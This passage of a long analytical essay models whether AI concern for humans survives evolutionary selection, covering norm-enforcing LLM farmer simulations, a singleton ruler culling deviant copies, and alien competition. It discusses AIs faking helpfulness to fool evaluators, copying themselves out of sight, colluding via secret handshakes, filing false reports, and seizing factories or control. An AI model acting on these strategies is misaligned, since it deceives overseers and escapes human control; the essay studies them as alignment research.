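Enforcement helped. Humans received a larger share from norm enforcers than from ordinary enforcers, but norm enforcers refused so many trades that the total was smaller, and humans got about the same amount of beer from each group. The difference in shares could also be due to chance (*p* = 0.059).

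None of the rules lasted. Between rounds 80 and 100, humans received only about 6 percent of the beer on average across the three treatments. Farmers were still refusing many trades by then, even though much of the generosity this was meant to protect had disappeared.

### Whether rare mutants explain the collapse

Chassang's explanation is that norm enforcers can repel a few mutants, but mutants keep coming, and sooner or later enough of them succeed at once. His Proposition 3 describes a population of *N* farms, each either a norm enforcer or selfish, in which one farm changes hands at a time. Mutations are very rare and equally likely in both directions. Nearly all the time, then, the whole population is of one type. How long it stays that way depends on the chance that a single mutant's descendants take over:

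- A selfish mutant among norm enforcers succeeds with probability $1/(2-s)^{N-1}$.
- A norm enforcer among selfish farmers succeeds with probability $\left((1-s)/(2-s)\right)^{N-1}$.

Comparing the two gives the long-run share of norm enforcers:

$$\frac{(1-s)^{N-1}}{1+(1-s)^{N-1}}$$

With 100 farms that give away half their beer, the share is about 10⁻³⁰. If *s* is only 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, the fraction of the Sun's light that Earth receives, the share is 49 percent in a population of 100 million and 1 percent in a population of ten billion.

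The calculation gives the same formula for altruists, who never refuse a trade. Refusing to trade protects a selfish majority as well as a caring one, and over unlimited time the two effects cancel out. But enforcement changes how long a takeover takes. In a population of 100 altruists that share half their beer, a single selfish mutant has a 50 percent chance of taking over. Among 100 norm enforcers, its chance is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸.

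Proposition 3 therefore can't explain the collapse in the simulation. Even if every farm had produced a new selfish mutant in every round, and each mutant had competed separately, the chance that any of those 10,000 mutants took over would have been about four in 100 trillion. Chance has a larger effect when 40 farms are replaced at once, but a lone mutant would still almost never take over.

Frequent changes are a better explanation. Each round, a farm has a one-in-four chance of having one of the ten slots in its list rewritten, so it has a 2.5 percent chance of losing its sharing rule this way. At that rate, half of all lines of descent would lose the original rule within about 27 rounds, even without selection. A rough calculation from the fitness formula suggests that norm enforcers can persist only if fewer than about 4 percent of them turn selfish per round. Rewrites alone might stay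 under that limit, but the model also revised every farm's whole list each round, which could easily have pushed the rate above it.

The written rules also had a loophole that the mathematical model leaves out, because farmers in the model either share fully or not at all. A farmer that cut its giving from 50 to 40 percent still passed its partners' check and had 20 percent more beer to invest. Selection and rewriting thus pushed in the same direction, and the averages do not separate their effects. A control group with random replacement, like the one in the arithmetic market, would show how much of the decline came from selection.

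The long-run share is also a poor guide for a very large population, because such a population would never reach its long-run balance. Among 100 million norm enforcers that give up only Earth's daylight, a single selfish mutant's chance of taking over would be about one in 10 to the power of 30 million. The norm would be in danger only if changes of mind were common enough, or well enough coordinated, to turn nearly half the population selfish.

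### Enforcers that wait for a majority

Chassang's remedy is a pragmatic norm enforcer, which shares and enforces only when its own type is common. In the mathematical version, it trades with everyone and gives humans nothing while its type is a minority. It starts refusing to trade with other types once its own type reaches a threshold of at least half the population. It starts sharing at a higher threshold, which must be at least two-thirds if it will eventually give away half its beer. With these thresholds, it never expands more slowly than a selfish farmer. Chassang proves that if mutations are rare and these are the only two types, the population spends at least half its time with nearly everyone pragmatic and humans receiving their full share.

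The simulated version was less strict. Its farmers were to return at least half their beer if their partner had committed to sharing, and 30 percent otherwise. They applied all their trading restrictions only if farmers as a whole had returned more than 40 percent in the previous round. Otherwise, they required only that a partner return something. Humans received 33.0 percent of the beer, or 4,334 units, about a quarter more than from ordinary norm enforcers (*p* ≈ 0.05). Trades succeeded about as often as before. The humans' share still declined over the run, but it stayed higher than in the other treatments throughout.

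Pragmatic enforcers also did best when Chassang repeated the experiment with two weaker models. Humans received 34.4 percent with Qwen3-8B, and 42.1 and 39.9 percent in two single runs with GPT-5-mini. The advantage of norm enforcers over ordinary enforcers was less reliable, and it reversed in one of the GPT-5-mini runs.

Living humans could not survive long under the mathematical version of this policy, because they would get nothing whenever the pragmatists were outnumbered. A guaranteed minimum like the simulation's 30 percent avoids this but again makes pragmatists grow more slowly than selfish AIs. A pragmatic minority would also struggle to become a majority again. Since it behaves exactly like the selfish majority, it grows no faster and could reach half the population only by luck. In a population of a billion, a single pragmatist's descendants would have roughly a one in 500 million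 chance of doing so. In the meantime, selection would not preserve their principle of helping humans, because they would not be acting on it.

### Enforcing a much smaller sacrifice

A small concern for humans would require far less than giving away half of everything. If AIs gave up only the sunlight that reaches Earth, selfishness would be much easier to punish. A farmer that refused to contribute would save less than half a billionth of its output, but it would lose a whole round's output each time a partner refused to trade with it. The farmer would therefore be worse off if more than about one partner in two billion refused.

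However, the enforcers lose those trades too. If 1 percent of farmers are selfish, an enforcer that refuses to trade with them gives up 1 percent of its output, about 22 million times as much as it gives to humans. Farmers that shared but traded with everyone would quickly outgrow it. Norm enforcers can prevent this while they are a majority, but only by also refusing to trade with these lenient farmers, which loses them even more trades.

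A boycott is therefore a clumsy way to enforce such a small contribution. AIs could instead charge non-contributors slightly higher prices. A surcharge of one part in a billion would take more than a non-contributor saves, and the enforcer would keep the profit. This would work only if traders did not undercut one another by waiving the surcharge, a possibility Chassang's model does not cover.

Real AIs might also respond to penalties better than his farmers do. The farmers act on inherited principles regardless of future punishment, so enforcement works only by replacing them. An AI that could foresee the penalty might contribute to avoid it, even if it didn't care about humans. Humans would be just as well fed, but only while the penalty remained in force.

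All these penalties work only if AIs need one another. In the farming game, selfish farmers fail because they meet partners at random and rarely meet each other. If five selfish barley farmers could find five selfish hops farmers, they could trade every round and invest twice as much as the norm enforcers around them. A single AI that grew both crops would not need a partner. Chassang acknowledges that this kind of enforcement cannot work if production becomes concentrated and integrated. After a takeover, an AI with its own mines, factories and power stations could ignore a boycott.

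### Principles that others can read

Refusing to trade with selfish partners protects humans only if a farmer can tell which partners are selfish. Economists have studied similar situations in which players can see each other's preferences. A visible preference can work as a commitment, because others know in advance how its holder will treat them. In *Evolutionary stability of discrimination under observability*, Herold and Kuzmics (2009) showed that preferences that depend on the opponent's type can sustain any symmetric outcome that gives each player more than its minmax value, the most it can guarantee itself however its opponent acts. So AIs that could read one another's goals might keep each other caring about humans, but they might also enforce almost any other norm, including ignoring humans.

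Selfish AIs can also benefit from being able to recognize one another. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* describes a "secret handshake", in which mutants imitate an inefficient population when dealing with its members but act efficiently with one another. Supporting humans is inefficient if judged only by how fast AIs grow. Mutant AIs that could recognize each other by a sign enforcers missed might share with humans after trading with an enforcer, but keep everything after trading with one another.

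An even simpler trick is to display the right principles and ignore them. An AI that did this would trade with everyone while giving up nothing for humans. Chassang points out that publishing an agent's constitution does not show that the agent applies it to every important decision, and that checking might expose trade secrets. He suggests judging partners by their observed behavior. This could work well for a contribution as visible as a gap in a ring of solar collectors, but an AI would find it harder to check whether a distant partner was secretly planning to seize Earth.

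AIs could pool what they observed, and Chassang recommends training agents to recognize and report bad behavior. But Ye and Steinhardt (2026) found in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* that misaligned language-model agents filed false reports to get rid of competitors, without having been trained to do so. Mechanisms were harder to exploit when they tracked each agent's reliability and punished repeated abuse more heavily.

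### How human punishment differs

Human societies maintain many norms by punishing people who break them, and researchers studying this have met several of the same difficulties. Henrich and Boyd (2001) note that people who punish cheats benefit everyone, so cooperators who leave the punishing to others can exploit those who punish. These cooperators resemble the farmers that share without checking.

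*Group Cooperation without Group Selection* recounts Boyd and Richerson's model of human norm enforcement, in which people punish both defectors and cooperators who fail to punish. Such punishment could stabilize any behavior, but the paper questions whether real people act this way. AIs might find it easier to enforce norms like this if they could inspect one another's rules.

People also tend to wait for support before they punish, somewhat as pragmatic enforcers do. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010) observe in *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare* that people often punish free-riders as a group when this is an efficient way to sustain cooperation. According to *Perceived Shared Condemnation Intensifies Punitive Moral Emotions*, such coordination in effect removes the disadvantage punishers would otherwise have.

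The comparison fails because the norms have different effects on the groups that enforce them. *The evolution of altruistic punishment* (Boyd, Gintis and colleagues, 2003) tries to explain why people punish cheats even in one-off encounters, when earlier models suggested that cooperation among non-relatives was stable only in small groups. As Chassang summarizes the paper's answer, punishment keeps a group's members cooperating, which makes the group more successful, so competition between groups can favor it. Sending beer to humans doesn't benefit the farmers who send it. Even a group of AIs that enforces the norm perfectly grows more slowly than a group without it.

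Punishment can maintain norms that don't benefit a group. *Culture and group-functional punishment behaviour* gives food taboos and female genital cutting as examples, and argues that competition between groups selects the more beneficial norms. Such competition would work against a norm of concern for humans, because it puts a group at a disadvantage. The disadvantage is tiny if the norm only requires leaving Earth its daylight, but a community of AIs that can supply all its own needs still has no reason to adopt it.

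## How central control could stop selection on goals

Even a self-sufficient AI that can ignore a boycott can't ignore a ruler strong enough to switch it off. Bostrom argues that if unregulated competition would eliminate what we value, only a singleton, a single power with no rivals, could reliably prevent it. A smaller power could favor AIs that care about humans within its borders, but rivals that put everything into growth would outgrow it. A singleton could devote resources to humans indefinitely without being outgrown.

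The singleton might be one AI that took over alone, or a stable alliance of several. Bostrom thinks it could leave most of its members' lives undisturbed. It could let them experiment with new kinds of minds, as long as it kept the power to step in if an experiment went badly.

### Controlling which copies multiply

A ruler could try to stop unwanted types from arising, or change the rules so that they don't outcompete others. Bostrom thinks the first approach can help but isn't enough on its own. Checksums prevent copying errors, but agents also change as they learn, gain new abilities and meet new ideas, and a ban on all such change would leave a "fossilized world". He adds that the ban would come too late if some of the original population already wanted to multiply whatever the consequences.

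The simplest rule is that only the ruling AI may make new agents, either from one master file or from a retrained agent whose goals it has tested. Heylighen advises against giving AI agents the power to replicate, because selection for "virality" could turn them into something like an intelligent computer virus. His advice is for humans, but a ruling AI would have the same reason to stop other agents from copying themselves. To enforce the rule, it would have to control the master file and every machine that could run a copy.

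Taxes would let the ruler influence growth without inspecting anyone's goals. Suppose AIs that care about humans spend 1 percent of their income on them and reinvest the rest, while other AIs reinvest everything. A 1 percent tax on the others would make both kinds grow equally fast, and a 1.5 percent tax would make the caring AIs grow faster. The ruler could also collect 1 percent from everyone and support humans itself. Whether an AI cares about humans would then no longer affect its fitness.

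Bostrom prefers taxes and subsidies to a general ban, because agents he wouldn't want to take over can still do useful work. He would reserve bans for the most dangerous types.

### When a deviant line dies out

Suppose one copy slips past these controls, stops caring about humans and starts copying itself in secret. Let *n* be the number of deviants that each deviant leaves in the next generation if nobody interferes, and let *r* be the chance that the ruler removes each of them. The line shrinks on average if

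$$n(1-r)<1$$

If each deviant has two offspring and the ruler removes 60 percent of them, each deviant leaves an average of 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 surviving offspring. A thousand deviants become about 800 in the next generation, then 640, and eventually none. A line that begins with one deviant produces an average of five, including the first, before it dies out. If the ruler removes 40 percent, the average rises to 1.2 surviving offspring, and a single deviant has about a 56 percent chance of founding a line that keeps growing.

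The ruler can therefore succeed without the complete control that the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research called for. But the faster deviants copy themselves, the larger the fraction the ruler has to remove. If each deviant makes ten copies per generation, the ruler has to catch more than 90 percent of them. If deviants double every day and the ruler inspects every 30 days, they multiply about a billionfold between inspections, and the ruler has to catch all but about one in a billion. Control over hardware helps because it reduces the number of copies each deviant can make.

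New deviants may also keep appearing. If a population of a billion AIs produces 1,000 new deviants each generation, and each existing deviant leaves an average of 0.8 deviants in the next generation, the number at large settles at 1,000/(1 − 0.8) = 5,000. If the average is 0.99, the number settles at 100,000.

A milder policy could shrink deviants' share of the population while their numbers still grew. If copies double each generation and the ruler removes 20 percent of deviants, each deviant leaves 1.6 successors. After 30 generations, one deviant has become 1.3 million, while one loyal copy has become more than a billion. Deviants are then only about one in 800 copies, but a million of them might be able to seize a factory or corrupt the inspectors.

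A ruler with no outside rivals still has to catch deviants early, because they can multiply faster than it can remove them. Suppose the number of deviants doubles each generation and the ruler can then remove at most a million. If there are 900,000 deviants, they double to 1.8 million, the ruler removes a million, and the remaining 800,000 are gone within three more generations. But if there are 1.1 million, they double to 2.2 million, and 1.2 million survive to double again. A single unnoticed deviant would grow to more than a million after 20 generations, which is too many for the ruler to eliminate.

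### Deviants that look loyal

The average catch rate can hide the most dangerous deviants. For example, 1,000 deviants might each leave two offspring, as do their descendants in each generation. The ruler catches 60 percent of the offspring in 990 of these lineages, but only 40 percent in the other ten, whose members hide better and pass on the skill. After 25 generations, the 990 lineages together have fewer than four members left on average, while the ten have about 950.

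Lo and Zhao work out how harsh a penalty should be when AIs can respond in this way. In their model humans are in control, but the arithmetic would be the same for an AI ruler. An evaluator judges whether each AI is helping humans, is wrong 10 percent of the time, and removes a fraction of the offspring of any AI it judges selfish. An AI that really helps gives up 10 percent of its growth. A selfish AI can accept the penalty, give up 15 percent of its growth to look helpful, or give up 20 percent to copy itself out of the evaluator's sight. The table shows each type's growth as a fraction of a selfish AI's growth without any control.

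| Offspring lost as a penalty | Openly selfish | Helps humans | Only looks helpful | Copies itself in secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | **0.910** | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 30% | 0.730 | **0.873** | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | **0.850** | 0.800 |

Helpful AIs grow fastest only if the penalty is between about 12 and 56 percent. Above that range, fakers grow fastest, because the evaluator sometimes punishes helpful AIs by mistake but never punishes a good fake. If each AI would otherwise leave two offspring, openly selfish lines start to die out only when the penalty passes the same 56 percent, so with these numbers a ruler can't eliminate them without giving fakers the advantage.

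A more accurate evaluator solves the problem in this example. If the error rate falls from 10 to 5 percent, helpful AIs grow fastest at every penalty above about 11 percent. A ruler would therefore gain more from better tests than from harsher punishment. Lo and Zhao assume that faking always works and always reduces growth by the same amount. An inspector able to read an AI's weights could change that.

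### Keeping the ruler's own goals fixed

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that a regime could take a snapshot of a perfectly loyal AI and continually replace its workforce with fresh copies. Any change in a copy's goals would last only until the next replacement. With no rival states, a world government's constitution might also survive for an extremely long time. A ruler that changed its mind could still undo all these protections.

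*Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that AI-run institutions could keep pursuing the same goals for millions of years or longer. Human rulers die and their successors reinterpret what they wanted, but an AI could store an exact record of its goals in many places, along with working copies of minds that understand the record, and consult them whenever a dispute arose.

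Bostrom adds a safeguard for minds that want to improve themselves. Before changing, a mind could copy itself and give the copy the power to reverse the change within some period if the copy judged that the original would not have approved. A ruler could use this method each time it upgraded itself, although the copy might not understand a mind much more capable than its own.

No one has tried any of this for even one human lifetime. Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* lists stability over billions of years among the weakest points in its own series on the importance of this century, and calls the series' main discussion of the idea "pretty hand-wavy".

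Stability is also hard to pass from one design to the next. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States might guarantee that its AI systems will never help it trample on other countries. One option is to build an AI that helps create a successor only if the successor carries the same guarantee. The paper points out that developers already struggle to steer one system reliably, and that steering many generations would presumably be harder. If each handover had a 99.99 percent chance of preserving the guarantee, the chance of it surviving 10,000 handovers would be about 37 percent.

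Another argument is that competition would continue inside a singleton. Departments compete for budgets, and parts of a single mind compete for attention or computing time. A department that exaggerates its results or expands its role may gain influence even if every agent in it started out loyal. If the ruler suppressed all this rivalry, it would lose a way of finding out which methods work, and might slowly decay until something overthrew it. Human history gives this argument some support, since today's most powerful societies are not the ones that suppress dissent most strictly. But those societies had to compete with others, whereas a singleton could decline a long way before anyone could replace it.

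If control did end, concern for humans might not vanish at once. In Lo and Zhao's model, control changes which types are common but not which type grows fastest afterwards. Suppose caring AIs give up 5 percent of their growth each generation and, once the ruler is gone, gain nothing in return. After 50 generations, the ratio of caring to uncaring AIs would fall to about 8 percent of its starting value. If the ruler had kept uncaring AIs down to one in a million, they would need about 270 generations to match the number of caring AIs. If the ruler had removed every uncaring AI, the least caring type left would become dominant instead, at least until some AI changed its mind and became uncaring.

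### Bodies and cancer

Evolution has produced something like a singleton many times. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) reviews these "major transitions", in which entities that once reproduced independently became parts of a larger individual. Genes joined into chromosomes, single cells formed bodies, and some animals formed colonies. In each case the parts lost much of their independence. Cells in an animal's body, for example, lost the freedom to reproduce independently, and reproduction passed to the germline, the cells that produce eggs and sperm.

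A ruler could stop selection on the goals of its AI workers by regularly replacing them with new copies from one master file. A worker's goals might change while it runs, but it would leave no descendants to inherit the change. Animal bodies limit selection among their cells in much the same way. A mutation can make a liver cell divide faster, but the cell's line normally ends when the animal dies. The next animal grows from a fertilized egg, so its cells begin with almost identical genes.

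Cancer shows how this arrangement can fail. A tumor is a line of cells that has escaped the body's limits on division and evolves to grow at the body's expense. Most tumors die with their host, but Rainey describes cancers in dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish whose cells spread from one animal to another. These cancers have become separate lineages and evolve by natural selection. The AI equivalent would be a deviant line that acquired its own factories and no longer depended on the ruler's hardware. Inspectors could deviate too, much as leukemia begins in the tissue that produces the body's immune cells.

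The comparison with cancer is closest for copies of one AI, which start out with the same goals just as an animal's cells start out with the same genes. It is weaker as evidence that a singleton would last. Animals have good defenses against cancer because those with poor defenses tended to die before they could reproduce. A singleton has no offspring and no other singletons to compete with, so selection hasn't tested its defenses, and they have to work the first time. Many animals also get cancer in old age, after they have reproduced, when selection against it is weak. To last a billion years, a singleton would have to avoid fatal failures the whole time.

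On the other hand, a ruler could examine its subjects far more thoroughly than an immune system can, because it could read every bit of their weights and memories. If it found a suspicious change, it could restore an earlier version instead of destroying the agent.

### Control between the stars

Within a solar system, a signal takes hours at most to reach the main planets, so a ruler could respond quickly. The nearest other star is 4.2 light-years away, so if a deviant line took over a colony there, the ruler would learn of it 4.2 years later, and a fleet sent at half the speed of light would take another 8.4 years to arrive. If the colony's industry doubled every year, it would be more than 6,000 times larger by then. An order would take about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy.

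A ruler can't supervise distant colonies directly, so it has to send colonists that already share its goals and will enforce them locally. Bostrom proposes giving every colonist a fundamental desire to obey the singleton's basic laws, one of which would require any descendants to have the same desire. As technology improved, the colonists would have to check their descendants more carefully, so that the chance of defection approached zero.

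The chance of a new colony going wrong would have to be extremely small. If colonists eventually settled 10²² stars, and each new colony had an independent one-in-a-million chance of going wrong, about 10¹⁶ colonies would do so. To expect fewer than one, the ruler would need a failure rate below one in 10²² per colony. But failures might not be independent, because colonies with the same design would share its flaws. In that case, all of them might remain loyal, or most might go wrong in the same way.

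Loyal neighbors could contain a few deviant colonies deep inside settled territory. A deviant colony at the frontier is more dangerous because it can race ahead into unclaimed space, where nobody can stop it. Bostrom suggests that a singleton could delay large-scale colonization until it had the technology to keep its colonies stable. A thousand years of preparation would reduce its final territory by only about three millionths, according to the earlier calculation for a civilization without rivals.

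### Rivals that merge or make a deal

Several AIs might become a singleton by agreement. Bostrom considers a permanent wartime alliance possible and notes that it would in effect be a singleton. An AI that cared about humans could make protecting them a condition of joining such an alliance, and the winners could not abandon that promise after the war.

A minority that cares about humans has a good bargaining position if it wants little. Suppose it controls 1 percent of the Sun's output and cares only that Earth keeps its daylight. It would have about 22 million times as much energy as it needs. It could offer nearly all its share to the majority in return for a binding promise to leave a gap in the solar collectors, and both sides would be better off than if they fought.

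The AIs could divide their resources or build a joint successor with a combination of their goals. A division leaves each side free to grow, so selection can resume between them unless they agree on limits to growth and can enforce them. A joint successor ends that competition, but if it gives human welfare only a small weight, it may still use every star for its other goals. Humans are safer if the agreement reserves a fixed amount of resources for them, or if the successor places a high value on giving them a small amount of help and a much lower value on any further help.

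Rainey distinguishes evolutionary transitions among relatives, such as cells in a body, from those between unrelated partners, such as the two microbes whose union produced complex cells. One microbe contributed to the nucleus, while the other became the mitochondrion, which supplies the cell with energy but has lost most of its genes and is controlled by the nucleus. Rainey uses this history to warn that humans could end up subordinate if they merged with AI. A caring AI that handed over its factories and its right to copy itself would also become subordinate, and it might have less protection than mitochondria, which the cell still needs. Once the larger partner had those factories, only the binding promise would protect humans.

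### Whose goals the ruler preserves

Central control would preserve the ruler's goals whatever they were. Bostrom accepts that a singleton could make an oppressive regime global and permanent. *Demonstrating Restraint* similarly notes that someone could use technology that permanently fixes how AIs behave to lock in badly chosen or malicious principles.

A ruler with even a small concern for humans can act on that concern for as long as it stays in power, because no competitor gains when it does. If the ruler has no such concern, humans could be worse off under its control than under loose competition. Under competition, some AIs might come to care about humans through persuasion or learning. If letting sunlight reach Earth barely slowed these AIs' growth, the conversion of other AIs could be enough by itself to keep their numbers high. A strict ruler with no concern for humans would remove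 them along with all other AIs whose goals deviated from the ones it enforced.

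## Whether expected contact with alien civilizations would favour expansionist goals

A ruler that had ended all competition in its own territory could still run into another civilization. If AIs elsewhere are also spreading from star to star, whoever controls this part of space may eventually meet them, and may prepare for the meeting long before it happens. Arguments about such rivals often run three claims together:

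1. Civilizations with expansionist goals will end up holding most of space.
2. Rivalry with aliens will change which goals win inside a single civilization.
3. An AI that foresees rivals will expand faster, although it wants the same things as before.

Any of these can be true without the others. Suppose one AI rules Earth, wants to prove theorems, has a small concern for humans and never lets its copies' goals change. Expansionist aliens might still take more territory than it does, and it might hurry to expand because it expects them. But rivalry can't select among goals in a population whose members all have the same ones, so the AI would keep supporting humans.

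### The grabby aliens model

The best-known estimate of when such a meeting would happen comes from Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*. They call a civilization grabby if it expands fast, visibly changes the space it controls and lasts until another grabby civilization displaces it. In their model, all grabby civilizations expand at the same speed *s*, and none can arise inside another's territory. Elsewhere, the chance that one has arisen in a given region by time *t* grows as

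$$\left(\frac{t}{k}\right)^n$$

where *k* sets how common they are and *n* sets how steeply the chance rises. The whole pattern then depends on only three numbers: *k*, *n* and *s*.

The exponent *n* comes from the number of "hard steps" in evolution, steps so unlikely that each would usually take far longer than a planet stays habitable. If a planet completes them all in time, the steps and the time left over have about the same average length. Earth will probably stay habitable for complex life for another 1.1 billion years, out of a total of about 5.4 billion, which suggests about four hard steps. Life appeared after about 0.4 billion years, which suggests about 12. Hanson and colleagues use six as their middle estimate of *n* and consider anything from three to 12 plausible.

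If an advanced civilization requires six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long has a million times the chance of producing one. Most stars will outlast the Sun, so most civilizations should appear much later than ours. Hanson and colleagues explain our early arrival by proposing that grabby civilizations will soon fill the universe, so any civilization that arises on an unclaimed planet has to arise early. They estimate *k* by assuming that the present is a typical date for a grabby civilization to begin.

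They estimate the speed from the empty sky. By their calculation, grabby civilizations already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe, so we would probably see some of them if they were slow. If a civilization set out from a billion light-years away and spread at half the speed of light, people on Earth could watch it coming for a billion years. At 90 percent of the speed of light, they would have only about 110 million years. Hanson and colleagues conclude that aliens expand at more than half the speed of light, and they give detailed results for two cases:

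| Speed and *n* | Middle half of starting dates, after the Big Bang | Middle half of waiting times until contact |
|---|---|---|
| Half the speed of light, *n* = 6 | 15.3 to 21.2 billion years | 0.5 to 2.2 billion years |
| Three-quarters of the speed of light, *n* = 12 | 13.5 to 16.0 billion years | 0.2 to 0.9 billion years |

They expect a civilization descended from humans to meet aliens in roughly 200 million to two billion years, and each grabby civilization to end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies.

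### How far to trust the estimate

The hard steps are one weak point in the model. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) notes that in 2025 Mills and colleagues criticized the model's assumption about how evolution proceeds. If the steps were less hard, the date of humanity's appearance would be less surprising, and no deadline would be needed to explain it.

The argument from our early date also depends on whom we compare ourselves with. Suppose a crowded universe produces 1,000 civilizations before grabby ones fill it, while an emptier universe produces a million. If we are equally likely to be any civilization in our universe, we are certain to be among the first 1,000 if it is the crowded one, but have only a one in 1,000 chance if it is the emptier one. So our early date favors the crowded universe. But nearly all individual observers in the crowded universe live inside a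 grabby civilization, long after today. If we compare ourselves with individual observers instead, finding ourselves outside a grabby civilization counts against the crowded universe.

The model also requires civilizations to expand fast, last for billions of years, change the look of their territory, keep newcomers from arising there, and begin at dates that follow the power law. If each of these five assumptions independently had a 50 percent chance of being right, there would be about a 3 percent chance that all five were right.

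*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) disputes the assumption that expanding civilizations would visibly change the space they occupy. Machines might spread without capturing most of the light of the stars they pass, which would make an empty sky weaker evidence that nobody is expanding. Hanson and colleagues accept that their estimate of expansion speed would fail if the changes were too subtle for us to have noticed. *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024) adds that a mostly full universe with an empty region around us is in tension with the cosmological principle, the assumption that the universe looks much the same everywhere on large scales.

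These criticisms leave the date of contact very uncertain. Contact will come later or never if civilizations are rarer than the model assumes, but it could come sooner if they are quiet.

### Whether expansionist goals win more space

A few grabby civilizations would be enough to take most of the occupied space. If one civilization in 10,000 takes a million galaxies and each of the others keeps only its own, the grabby one holds about 99 percent of the total. But it need not have an expansionist goal. It might want galaxies for proving theorems or supporting happy people, and the model would apply equally.

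In *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis*, Buhler (2023) argues that, other things being equal, the agents with the most resources will tend to have values that favour acquiring them. He assumes that almost any agent has some reason to gather resources and spread, but that some values favour this more than others. For example, an agent that values spreading for its own sake will probably colonize more, or more efficiently, than one that dislikes polluting space.

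Buhler considers this conclusion trivially true but is unsure how much difference it makes. If a civilization fixes its values early, selection within it ends and only selection between civilizations remains. Otherwise, he expects selection within civilizations to matter far more, because it has much more opportunity to operate. He also thinks advanced AI would speed up this internal selection.

One reader of Buhler's post objected that selection between civilizations is extremely weak and selection within them fairly weak, because strong selection needs many different agents that compete for a long time. The reader's example was that the people now trying to control advanced AI seem more grabby than average, but not drastically so. Another reader argued that with good enough engines, even a slightly grabby civilization would travel at almost the speed of light, and an extremely grabby one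 could hardly go faster. Buhler himself raises Shulman's point that agents can colonize first and pursue their other goals later.

The grabby aliens model supports the doubts about selection between civilizations. By a rough geometric estimate, a civilization that starts at the same time as its neighbors but spreads 1 percent more slowly would end up with about 2 percent less territory. The same handicap was disastrous in the earlier race between AIs that started ten light-years apart, but alien civilizations start so far apart that they block one another before the faster ones can get around the slower. Their starting dates differ by billions of years, which would matter far more than a 1 percent difference in speed.

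Unclaimed space can also be claimed only once, so a 2 percent disadvantage does not compound over repeated rounds. Once it is all claimed, civilizations' goals have little further effect on their shares unless civilizations later conquer one another.

Selection may also have a narrower range of goals to act on than the full range of possible goals. Before a civilization can reach the stars, its founders have to win contests between species, states, companies and individuals, and similar contests elsewhere might favour similar winners. Will Aldred, replying to Buhler, suggests that AI could undo some of this narrowing. If AIs often end up with goals their makers did not intend, those goals may be spread more evenly across all possible goals.

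### Concern about suffering as a handicap

Buhler thinks his thesis supports the conclusion that the most powerful civilizations care little about suffering. An agent that only wants to create happy lives can expand first and create them later, but one that also wants to prevent suffering has to consider some dangers before it expands. It might meet another civilization and fight a terrible war, or its probes might run simulations that suffer while they work. It also has more to fear from a small error in its successors' values, because successors with almost the same values might create suffering on a huge scale.

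Joining a less scrupulous expedition and urging caution from within might not help. In a reply to a commenter, Buhler imagines "pure grabbers", who value expansion almost for its own sake, and "safe grabbers", who want it only if it is safe. If safe grabbers join the pure grabbers' projects, they slow those projects down and gradually lose their places unless they stop urging caution.

One commenter argued that the strength of this effect depends on how many routes lead to the most advanced technology. If every route requires workers that suffer, only civilizations willing to create such workers will develop that technology, but if some routes don't, civilizations with scruples can develop it too. Nobody knows whether such routes exist.

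Concern for living humans handicaps an AI much less than a general concern about suffering does. An AI with a small concern for humans has to protect only one planet and may not mind what happens to simulated workers elsewhere. The argument therefore gives little reason to expect competition with aliens to remove concern for humans.

### What distant rivals would change at home

Aliens hundreds of millions of years away do not compete for factories in the solar system, so if some AI lineages here already grow faster than others, they do so regardless of aliens. Expecting contact could affect this competition mainly by changing the rules under which the lineages compete.

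For example, a ruler might let frontier colonies redesign their successors freely, hoping to spread faster. If this made the frontier 1 percent faster, the ruler would gain about 2 percent more territory, by the earlier estimate. But if it also created a 5 percent chance that colonists with other goals would take over everything, the ruler would expect to lose more than it gained. A ruler that understood this would keep control of its colonists' goals. Rival lineages might see the common threat as a reason to unite.

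An AI that expects rivals can expand without any change in its goals. *What can we say about the cosmic host* (2026), a forum essay, describes an argument by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg that a society content to stay at home might still colonize space to keep others, including its own splinter groups, from taking it. An AI that wanted only one star could therefore settle a million galaxies as a buffer. It would look expansionist, but it would have no new reason to want Earth.

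Hurrying to claim territory before aliens do would also give an AI little reason to neglect humans. Suppose keeping humans alive delays the AI's departure by a year, and it meets aliens 200 million years later, with both sides expanding at half the speed of light. The border would then be a quarter of a light-year closer to the AI's starting point, and the AI would lose less than a hundred-millionth of its territory.

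### War at the border

Hanson and colleagues leave open whether civilizations fight or keep peaceful borders when they meet. In the discussion of Buhler's *The (short) case for predicting what Aliens value*, a reader asked whether an AI that controlled more matter could overrun one that controlled less. Buhler said he didn't know.

If defence is much stronger than attack, most differences in resources won't matter. Suppose an attacker needs ten times the defender's resources to win. A civilization with a fifth of its neighbour's resources is then safe, and could give up nearly half of what it has before it was in danger. Borders stop moving soon after contact, and each civilization can spend its surplus on whatever it likes, including humans.

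If attack is stronger, a small difference in resources could in principle decide who survives. Economists often describe contests with a formula in which the chance that side 1 defeats side 2 is

$$\frac{R_1^{\,m}}{R_1^{\,m}+R_2^{\,m}}$$

Here $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the two sides' resources, and *m* measures how reliably the richer side wins. If the two sides have equal resources, a side that gives up a tiny fraction δ of its resources lowers its chance of winning by *m*δ/4.

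A civilization with a million galaxies would have about 10¹⁴ stars if galaxies average 100 million stars each, as Hanson and colleagues assume. If these stars were like the Sun, the sunlight reaching Earth would be about five parts in 10²⁴ of their output. *m* would have to be about 10²² for this to change the chance of victory by even one percentage point. War would then be so predictable that an advantage of one part in 10²¹ practically guaranteed victory. Earth's matter and energy would also take hundreds of millions of years to reach the front, so they would be of little use there.

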